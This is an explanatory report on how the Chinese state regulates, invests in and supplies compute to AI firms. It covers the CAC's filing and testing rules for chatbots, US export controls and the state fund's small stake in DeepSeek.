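# Chinese AI regulation and the state's role in AI firms and compute supply

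## The state, the platform firms and the smaller labs

China and the United States are the two largest centres of AI development. Private companies build most of China's leading models. The Chinese state regulates these companies, owns shares in some of them, plans data centres, and influences their access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In December 2026 an industry ministry official put the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 179 billion US dollars) and the number of firms in it at more than 6,600, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

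*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that China's top six AI firms take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A company like Alibaba can pay for chips with money from its retail business, but a small lab has to find an investor, often a larger competitor or the state.

### State bodies and their powers

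Communist Party commissions set political direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans. The agencies below them write almost all the AI rules. The analyst Matt Sheehan describes this system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and warns that outsiders can only guess at much of its internal politics.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, has led the writing and enforcement of binding AI rules, mostly to control political content. Developers must register generative AI services with the CAC before releasing them to the public, so it can delay a release. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

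The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency and has considerable power over funding. It became involved in AI through data centres, including a programme to build them in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, for users on the crowded east coast. After the US chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership apparently also told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works. The visible sign of the new role is that since mid-2023 the NDRC has signed important AI regulations second, right after the CAC.

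The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and technical standards, and its institutes test and certify products. Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT, is also responsible for state-owned assets. Both roles give him influence over whether state bodies may buy foreign AI chips. The commerce ministry runs China's export controls and responds to foreign restrictions. In October 2026 it protested when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). In sensitive cases, though, the NDRC can bypass the commerce ministry and intervene itself.

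Asia Society calls the arrangement "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another. One agency can approve a firm's purchase and another can still object to it.

### The companies

The platform firms are large internet companies with their own AI models, and four matter most here. Alibaba's main business is online retail, Tencent's is the messaging app WeChat, ByteDance's is the video apps Douyin and TikTok, and Baidu's is web search. All four also rent out computing power. According to *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, Alibaba led the Chinese market for AI cloud services in the first half of 2025, and ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all had meaningful shares. A small lab that rents chips in China is therefore quite likely to rent them from a rival.

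The independent labs develop models outside the platform firms. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu and MiniMax went public around the start of 2026. The word "independent" applies only loosely to some of them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

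Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China and 4 in the United States. The count excludes US companies that keep their large models closed, so it is better evidence of how many Chinese developers work at this scale than of which country is ahead. The field is also shrinking. The Shanghai conference featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

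Huawei, a telecoms-equipment maker under US sanctions since 2019, designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese AI chips. It also has a cloud business and its own AI models, so platform firms that buy Ascend chips are buying from a competitor. Huawei relies on the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) to make the chips. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that its foreign rivals use to print the finest circuits. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that a usable domestic machine was about five years away.

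### Why compute matters

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are determined during training. The model predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave fast processors idle. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, consists of many smaller jobs. For these, a chip's memory speed often matters more than its calculating speed.

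A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, and inference at two. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

Generating thirty billion answers takes as much compute as the training run did. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day reaches that number in a month. Developers also need chips for experiments, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* treats as a third use alongside training and inference. A lab that is short of chips has to choose between serving its current users and developing its next model.

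Chips differ so much that counting them is of little use, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion such operations a second and the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China, at about 296 trillion, so one H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory, the links between chips and software quality. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100, although its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference.

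Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, but only on rated performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that this may differ from what the chips deliver in use. Epoch AI's ownership data also assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a lab that rents all its chips appears to have none.

China has far less AI compute than the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a report on Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

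US export controls account for part of this. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips, and the tools for making advanced chips, to China. The rule covered chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links to other chips. Within months Nvidia was selling cut-down versions, the A800 and H800. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes these chips and the US response in October 2023. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, officials had concluded that the permitted chips could train models nearly as well as the best ones, so they based the rule on computing power, and slower links no longer exempted a chip. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, judges that the 2022 controls had a modest effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and kept buying the compliant ones. Other ways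 around the controls included smuggling and remote access (using chips in a foreign data centre over a network). A further US rule addressed remote access in November 2026.

### Policy since 2017

In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Regulation was light, the science ministry took the lead, and cities competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. Chinese start-ups' share of worldwide equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.

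From 2020 to 2022 the government cracked down on the platform firms. It halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars, and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi right after its US listing. State entities took board seats at some companies. The CAC gained the most from these years, writing rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and building the algorithm registry that it later adapted for chatbots.

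ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, just as the economy slowed to 3.1 per cent growth in 2022. The CAC first responded in April 2023 with a draft rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which is effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer.

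The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. The history fits, but it includes very few changes of direction. Technological confidence and economic growth also rose and fell together until 2025, so those years can't show which of the two the leaders were reacting to. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 restored official confidence, but venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Beijing has since tightened control with new rules for labelling AI-generated content, while also introducing a much larger programme of support.

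That programme is AI Plus, an effort to spread AI through industry, public services and government. The State Council's guidelines of August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), set a target "penetration rate" for AI devices and software agents of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council did not define the rate, so it will be easy to declare success. In the passages on supply, which matter more for the labs, it promises support for AI chips, a national compute network and long-term state capital, and this time publicly names the NDRC as coordinator.

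The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other key technologies. It also intends to study very large computing clusters, lower the cost of compute for small firms, and explore computing infrastructure offshore. The plan also provides for stronger algorithm registration and closer supervision of platform firms.

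Jernite and colleagues stress that a five-year plan has legal force, since government bodies must draw up their own arrangements to match it and central funds go first to the projects it names. The analyst Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, regards five-year plans as high-level guidance that leaves the means open. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the plan requires officials to pursue AI but gives little detail on how much of it to build or where.

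### Beijing and the provinces

That vagueness leaves room for local competition. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local governments always proposed the same projects, including AI and computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Five weeks later the State Council instructed every province to carry out AI Plus to suit local conditions.

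Local officials have their own reasons to attract AI companies. Their superiors assess them on jobs, the business and tax base, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues, and an AI company helps with most of these. Officials cannot loosen the law for these companies, because local rules that contradict national ones are void, so they offer office space, quick logistics, some compute and, most valuable to the companies, access to city and provincial leaders. Many also want shares in return. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, since a state shareholder can put off foreign customers and governments.

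The rivalry gives a start-up several possible patrons, but it also scatters scarce chips. The consultant Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments build data centres with little regard for the power grid or demand. She reads the plan's language about "orderly" construction as Beijing taking back control over where capacity is built. A lab can receive, in the same month, an order from the central government to use fewer foreign chips and an offer of cheap computing from a city.

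### Three questions

The state and the firms get what they want from each other through bargaining as well as command. The state has formal authority over the firms, but Baidu helped to soften a national regulation and start-ups turn down state shareholders.

It is harder to settle who gains when the United States tightens its controls. Huawei gains customers who would have preferred Nvidia's chips. Platform firms can spread the cost over their other businesses, but small labs cannot. Supporters say the controls are meant to leave Chinese developers with slower domestic chips and make them spend engineering time adapting models to them. Critics answer that workarounds last once they are built. Graylin and colleagues include an assessment that the burden is real but that further tightening has diminishing returns. That assessment draws on conversations with Chinese practitioners, who have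 an obvious interest in looser controls.

Accounts conflict on how official secrecy and self-reliance (the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic technology) affect research. Lab leaders in Shanghai said in July 2026 that no one in government had pressed them to stop releasing open-weight models. The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering limits on the export of advanced models. The labs may not have been told, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the proposal may have been narrower than it sounded. Chinese agencies publish their regulations but often give guidance on chips and travel informally, and much of what is known about that guidance comes from unnamed sources.

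## Rules for releasing an AI service to the public

China's rules for AI services have accumulated since 2022, and a company has to comply with all of them. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained a text chatbot and wants to offer it to the public in mainland China as a phone app.

### Filing the algorithm and the service

The start-up has to file its algorithm under rules that took effect in March 2022. The CAC wrote them mainly for news feeds and video apps, whose algorithms select what hundreds of millions of people see. In January 2023 it extended the filing requirement to "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Companies that supply the underlying technology must file too, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains, so a lab cannot leave the filing to the app's operator.

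The chatbot needs a separate filing under the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the algorithm and service filings together "dual filing". The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC. The service filing starts at the CAC's provincial office and ends with the central CAC, which publishes the completed filings.

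Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file, but a chatbot that answers anyone's questions about the news almost certainly qualifies. Companies don't have to file for internal work, because the Measures cover only services to the public. A developer whose app connects over the internet to a model that another company has already filed only has to register the app with the local CAC office.

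By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 of these lighter registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of new entries, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A live app must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number. The procedure works much like licensing because a public chatbot without a number risks removal, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests that a company merely notifies the authorities.

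### What the model has to pass

The tests come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. First, the start-up samples every source of training data before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

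The standard lists 31 risks that the developer must look for in the chatbot's answers:

- Eight fall under "socialist core values". They include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, region, gender or occupation.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
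- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

The start-up needs at least 3,000 test questions, in three sets.

| Test | Questions in the set | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
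| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

A chatbot passes the harmful-content test if at least 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable, so it can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The test is stricter than it looks because the standard applies this threshold to the model's own output, before any filter. The company must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and update it weekly.

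The chatbot must answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and may refuse only 15 in a sample of 300. The developer therefore has to train the model to give answers that officials will accept, because a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

This standard is formally a recommendation, and its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". But it was written to support the filing process, so applicants have good reason to treat its numbers as pass marks. Some of the companies subject to that process helped draft the standard, including Baidu, the cloud arms of Alibaba and Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions on personal data and copyright while Chinese developers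 compete so hard and update their models so often.

CAC teams have audited developers rather than relying only on the companies' own results. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the audits focused on how often a model responds appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

### After the launch

Since September 2025 the start-up has also had to label what its chatbot produces. The law firm HSF Kramer describes two kinds of label, a visible notice on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for labels, and users must declare AI-generated material when they post it.

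While the service runs, the company must also employ monitoring staff in proportion to its size, suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and refresh its test questions every month. It must repeat its safety assessment after each important update, so a developer that makes such updates every few weeks is testing almost continuously.

The CAC also runs clean-up campaigns. In the first phase of one, from April to June 2025, the authorities took down more than 3,500 AI products, including small apps that run inside larger ones and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). A year later, the first phase of a new campaign dealt with more than 14,000, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC's two lists held only 2,200 entries by the end of October, so most of those products probably had no entry of their own. The campaigns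 seem to affect small, unregistered apps much more than the well-known labs.

If the start-up gives its chatbot a personality and markets it as a companion, it comes under further rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them article by article. The company must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. It may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. It must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and tell them every two hours how long they have been using it. App stores must check the assessment and filing before listing the app.

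The maximum fine under these rules is 200,000 yuan, or about 30,000 dollars, which even a small company could survive. An order to stop new sign-ups or close the service would harm a company far more.

The companion rules appeared in spring 2026, along with new ethics reviews for AI projects, standards for humanoid robots and a draft regulation on digital humans (Han Kun, 2026). None of the four is specifically about agents, and the companion rules don't cover work assistants, so an agent that books travel or writes code mostly faces the same requirements as an ordinary chatbot.

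The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, changes less for the start-up. It puts AI into a statute passed by the national legislature, which ranks above the agencies' own measures. According to HSF Kramer, the amendments provide for support of research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, and for ethical standards and safety oversight. The detailed duties remain in the measures and technical standards.

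### How the 2023 draft became softer

The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have been much harder for a start-up to comply with, because it required companies to guarantee that their data and output were accurate. The final Measures of July 2023 require only effective steps to improve the data, and the 2025 standard likewise calls for developers to "reduce" errors in the output. The CAC also exempted research that does not reach the public and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it repeating a prohibited answer, but it kept the bans on political content.

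The scholars who objected to the draft had proposed specific changes. Baidu had a more immediate interest, since it had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft appeared. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan published an analysis of the final Measures titled, in the Carnegie Endowment's translation, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Zhang is also listed among the drafters of the later testing standard.

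Within the government, the NDRC was promoting a requirement that agencies assess the economic effects of new regulations. The Carnegie Endowment finds many of the experts' suggestions in the final text, which is good evidence that the CAC took outside views into account. But it's unclear whose arguments mattered most, because Baidu lobbied in private and the NDRC wanted much the same thing as the experts.

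Han Kun (2025) noted that the December draft of the companion rules left it unclear whether they would cover a chatbot that only answers factual questions. The final April text explicitly excludes such services, along with customer service, education and research tools.

China still has no general AI law. In August 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an unofficial model law, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, but the government put off its own plans while it tried to catch up with ChatGPT. Delegates to the national legislature called for a law again in June 2025, and in July 2026 the NDRC said it would speed up the legislation, according to Merits & Tree. Until a law passes, the CAC can add a rule for each new kind of product without waiting for the legislature. This is quick but leaves companies with a growing number of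 overlapping duties.

### What regulators mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in the testing standard it mostly means control over content. The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes human control, although officials could interpret the entries on terrorism and national security broadly enough to cover some misuse. The standard does require developers to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. But the start-up could pass every test in the table without finding out whether its chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

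Even content control may have relaxed a little. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials now worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions.

Concern about misuse and loss of control is newer. Around the start of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those international developers had signed in Seoul, and Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Xi Jinping has also warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

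Two contributors to Graylin and colleagues came back from the July 2026 conference in Shanghai with different impressions of how far this has gone. Alvin Wang Graylin is sceptical. Contacts close to the regulators told him that safety in practice means security and information control. He found that labs treat safety as compliance, pay little attention to chemical or biological misuse, and mostly do not prioritise loss of control. Several people in the labs told him that a chip shortage makes developers more likely to cut corners on safety, an argument that also serves their interest in looser US export controls.

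Paul Triolo is more favourable. He calls Xi's remarks on safety at the conference "groundbreaking" and describes a growing network of institutions that can evaluate advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Researchers in Beijing work on catastrophic risks and risks from autonomous agents. But Triolo acknowledges that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

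Triolo has good evidence that Chinese researchers are learning to test for dangerous capabilities, but Graylin more accurately describes what a developer has to do before launch. This assessment would change if the CAC added such tests to the filing process.

### Costs and delays

Much of the compliance work costs about the same for a chatbot with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Both need the keyword library, the 3,000 questions and people to check the answers. A platform firm can spread that cost over far more revenue, and it already employs people to moderate content. This suggests that the rules favour large firms. Labs told Graylin that they find the existing constraints burdensome, but neither they nor the CAC has published a figure for the cost, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is.

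The lighter registration reduces the burden for a company that only wants to build an app. Companies added 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, slightly more than the 497 full filings. A company that registers this way depends on whoever filed the model, which for a small company may be a platform firm that competes with it.

There are fewer developers than before, but compliance is only one possible reason. Graylin points to weak revenue from text services in China, which would push small developers out under any rules. Many organisations still develop very large models. Jernite and colleagues counted 15 Chinese publishers of large models, twelve of which have released one with at least 500 billion parameters.

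The number of filings shows no sign of a slowdown either. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from the CAC, as reported by Cui (2025) in *China Daily*, and the 2025 total is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Completed filings | New filings per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
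| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

Approvals can rise even as applicants wait longer, if applications rise faster. The CAC's notices list only completed filings and omit rejections, withdrawn applications and the time between finishing a model and launching it. One company can also file several services, so the table is a poor guide to the number of developers.

The best available figure on waiting times comes from Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports this figure and a total of 216 filed models, the most of any city. The officials were promoting their own programme, and an average does not show how long the slowest filings took. A start-up in another city, such as Hangzhou, may wait longer or get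 less help.

Two months is still a serious delay when competitors release new models several times a year. Labs that publish open-weight models may avoid part of it. The testing standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, and a downloadable file is not an interface of either kind. If regulators read the definition that way, a lab can publish its model's weights while the chatbot built on it is still waiting for a filing number.

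## The state fund's stake in DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and for almost three years financed it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, without outside investors. In 2026 the lab raised money twice, and a state-backed fund became a shareholder. Graylin and colleagues were therefore right when they called DeepSeek partly state-owned in July, though the fund then held only about 0.28 per cent. The size of the stake is on public record, but its reported terms come from unnamed sources.

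### How the first round grew

In April 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek was seeking outside capital for the first time, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Liang at first wanted only a small sum, partly to put a price on employees' stock options, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek nears $45 billion valuation as China's state chip fund leads round*. TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* gives the original target as roughly $300 million. Then Tencent and Alibaba entered talks, and within three weeks investors were discussing a valuation of $45 billion.

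DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 and earned about 475 million yuan in revenue, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, which gives no source for these figures.

The round closed in June. Two people with direct knowledge told The Information that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan (7.4 billion dollars) at a valuation above 50 billion dollars. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) lists the reported contributions. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. JD.com, NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital each put in 3 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which belongs to the central government, put in 1 billion.

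Under the deal's unusual terms, investors other than the state fund had to put their money into a limited partnership, in which Liang makes the decisions and the other partners supply capital. Those partners have no votes in DeepSeek and can't sell for five years unless the company lists on a stock exchange sooner, but they receive financial information and preferential access to later rounds. Only the state fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and no lock-up.

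Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The company registry later confirmed part of the account when it listed the partnership and the state fund as two separate new shareholders in July. The listing does not show whether the reported terms on votes and lock-ups are accurate.

### The chip fund and the AI fund

Early reports named a different state investor. FT中文网's *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*, a *Financial Times* article of 6 May, cited four people with knowledge of the talks who said the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", was seeking to lead the round. Chan's *China chip fund in talks to lead DeepSeek funding* relayed the story for Bloomberg the same day. The Big Fund has financed Chinese chipmakers since 2014, so a stake in an AI lab would have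 been a considerable change of purpose.

In June, Jiang and Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Liang had been the largest backer, contrary to the speculation about the Big Fund (*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*).

The AI fund and the chip fund (the Big Fund) are easy to confuse because the Big Fund's third phase, which began in 2024, supplied nearly all of the roughly 60 billion yuan the AI fund started with in January 2025. Big Fund money therefore reached DeepSeek through the AI fund. But a lead investor normally negotiates the price and puts in a large share, and the AI fund supplied about a fiftieth of the round. The *Financial Times* had described talks rather than a signed deal, so the Big Fund may have wanted the bigger role and failed to get it.

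### What a billion yuan bought

An investor's share after a funding round is the amount it paid divided by the company's value, including the new money. One of Jiang and Chen's sources put that value at about 400 billion yuan, which would give the state fund a 0.25 per cent stake.

A luggage maker supplied better evidence. Anhui Korrun, a listed company, had invested indirectly in DeepSeek and had to tell its shareholders, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Its subsidiary had paid 40 million yuan and ended up with 0.0114 per cent of the lab:

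- value of DeepSeek: 40 million ÷ 0.000114 ≈ 351 billion yuan
- state fund's share: 1 billion ÷ 351 billion ≈ 0.28 per cent

The registry lists the same figure for the fund and 8.52 per cent for the partnership, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股*. The other reported contributions are also consistent with this valuation, at which the partnership's shares are worth about 30 billion yuan. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that Tencent owns just over a third of the partnership, which comes to 10 billion yuan.

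These new shares do not include Liang's 20 billion. He may have invested it earlier, since TNW reports that he put in his own money in April and raised his direct holding from about 1 per cent to 34 per cent.

The state fund's 0.28 per cent stake gives it a vote but no control. Chinese company law generally requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block a change, about 120 times the fund's stake. Liang had all the voting rights before the round, according to 钛媒体. He also controls the partnership's votes, so if that report is right, he still had about 99.7 per cent of the votes afterwards.

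A private agreement could give the fund a veto or a board seat regardless of its size. The reported terms mention neither.

### More state money in the second round

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed the details, which 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises in Chinese. State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round. They included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life.

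| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 351 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' part of the money | 2% | 27% |
| AI fund's contribution | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Share of DeepSeek this bought | 0.28% | about 0.16% |

DeepSeek had doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, reportedly because it feared an AI bubble and because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries, according to 钛媒体. US export controls presumably account for much of that premium. If so, they increased the amount of capital DeepSeek needed, and state-owned companies were among the investors that could provide it.

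The second round used a new partnership, which holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The AI fund appears to have stayed outside it again. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists 31 new partners from the registry, and the fund is not among them. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.57 per cent of the partnership, so the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan. That is one billion less than the reported total, and the AI fund contributed one billion.

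The fund's first stake shrank to about 0.23 per cent when DeepSeek issued new shares, so its two purchases now come to roughly 0.39 per cent. All the state investors named in the reports together hold nearly 5 per cent:

- second round: 27% of 105.5 billion yuan ≈ 28.5 billion, or 4.6% of DeepSeek
- what remains of the first stake: about 0.23%

More than 90 per cent of this combined stake is in the new partnership. Liang owns 99 per cent of the company that manages the partnership, so China Mobile, which invested 8 billion yuan, probably has less formal say in DeepSeek than the AI fund, which invested 2 billion.

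Liang could set such terms because more investors wanted shares than could get them. Some asked for better terms through their fund managers and found almost no room to negotiate, according to 杨. One state investor did not invest because its own requirements ruled out such a structure.

### Golden shares and other state holdings

The state has more power per share in some platform firms. A "golden share" is a small stake, often 1 per cent, with special rights such as a veto over investment plans or the appointment of executives. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) trace the idea to a 2013 Party proposal for state media companies undergoing restructuring. A CAC-controlled fund has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, often with access to the board.

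The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is smaller than a typical golden share and has no reported special rights. The AI fund also differs from the CAC's fund, through which the CAC can part-own a platform firm's subsidiary while approving the firm's chatbots. This dual role gives the firm reason to listen to the CAC even if the CAC has no veto.

State-owned companies can also gain influence through business ties. China Mobile agreed to buy 15 per cent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, a stake that had fallen to about 12 per cent by 2021. The two companies also signed a cooperation agreement, and China Mobile received a seat on iFlytek's board and another on a committee that advises on strategy and research priorities. In return, China Mobile promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. No state investor is known to have comparable rights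 at DeepSeek.

Local governments often invest through private funds, which makes their money harder to trace. In DeepSeek's first round, the venture firm Monolith raised a special fund of 2.9 billion yuan. A Zhejiang provincial fund held 6.9 per cent of it and a Beijing state fund 5.5 per cent, according to reports on 证券时报's site. Those shares are worth about 200 million and 160 million yuan. The AI fund's billion yuan accounts for all of the widely quoted 2 per cent for state investors in the first round, so that figure leaves out the money invested through Monolith.

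A smaller lab is less able to refuse a state investor or dictate terms to one. Jiang and Chen give Moonshot's valuation as 30 billion dollars. At that price, a billion yuan would buy about half a per cent, nearly twice the stake the AI fund got for the same money in DeepSeek's first round. State-backed investors' influence over Moonshot would still depend on the rights they negotiated.

### Investor, regulator and customer

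Cheng and Lim, two legal scholars, argue that small state stakes like the one in DeepSeek are common. They read company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents, and did case studies of firms including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. They sort the state's dealings with private AI firms into three roles.

As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake or none in AI firms, and influences their strategy through board seats, golden shares and founders' ties to the Party. As a regulator, it relies heavily on local subsidies, tax relief and cheap land to get firms to follow national plans. As a customer, it buys AI systems but restricts what suppliers may do with government data, so suppliers often train on other data. This counts against a common theory that surveillance contracts give Chinese AI firms almost free data.

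The paper's main evidence on ownership is a table of the 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. The average state stake in December 2024 was 6.17 per cent, and ten of the companies had none. Without the camera maker Hikvision, in which the state held 41.6 per cent, the average falls to 3.6 per cent.

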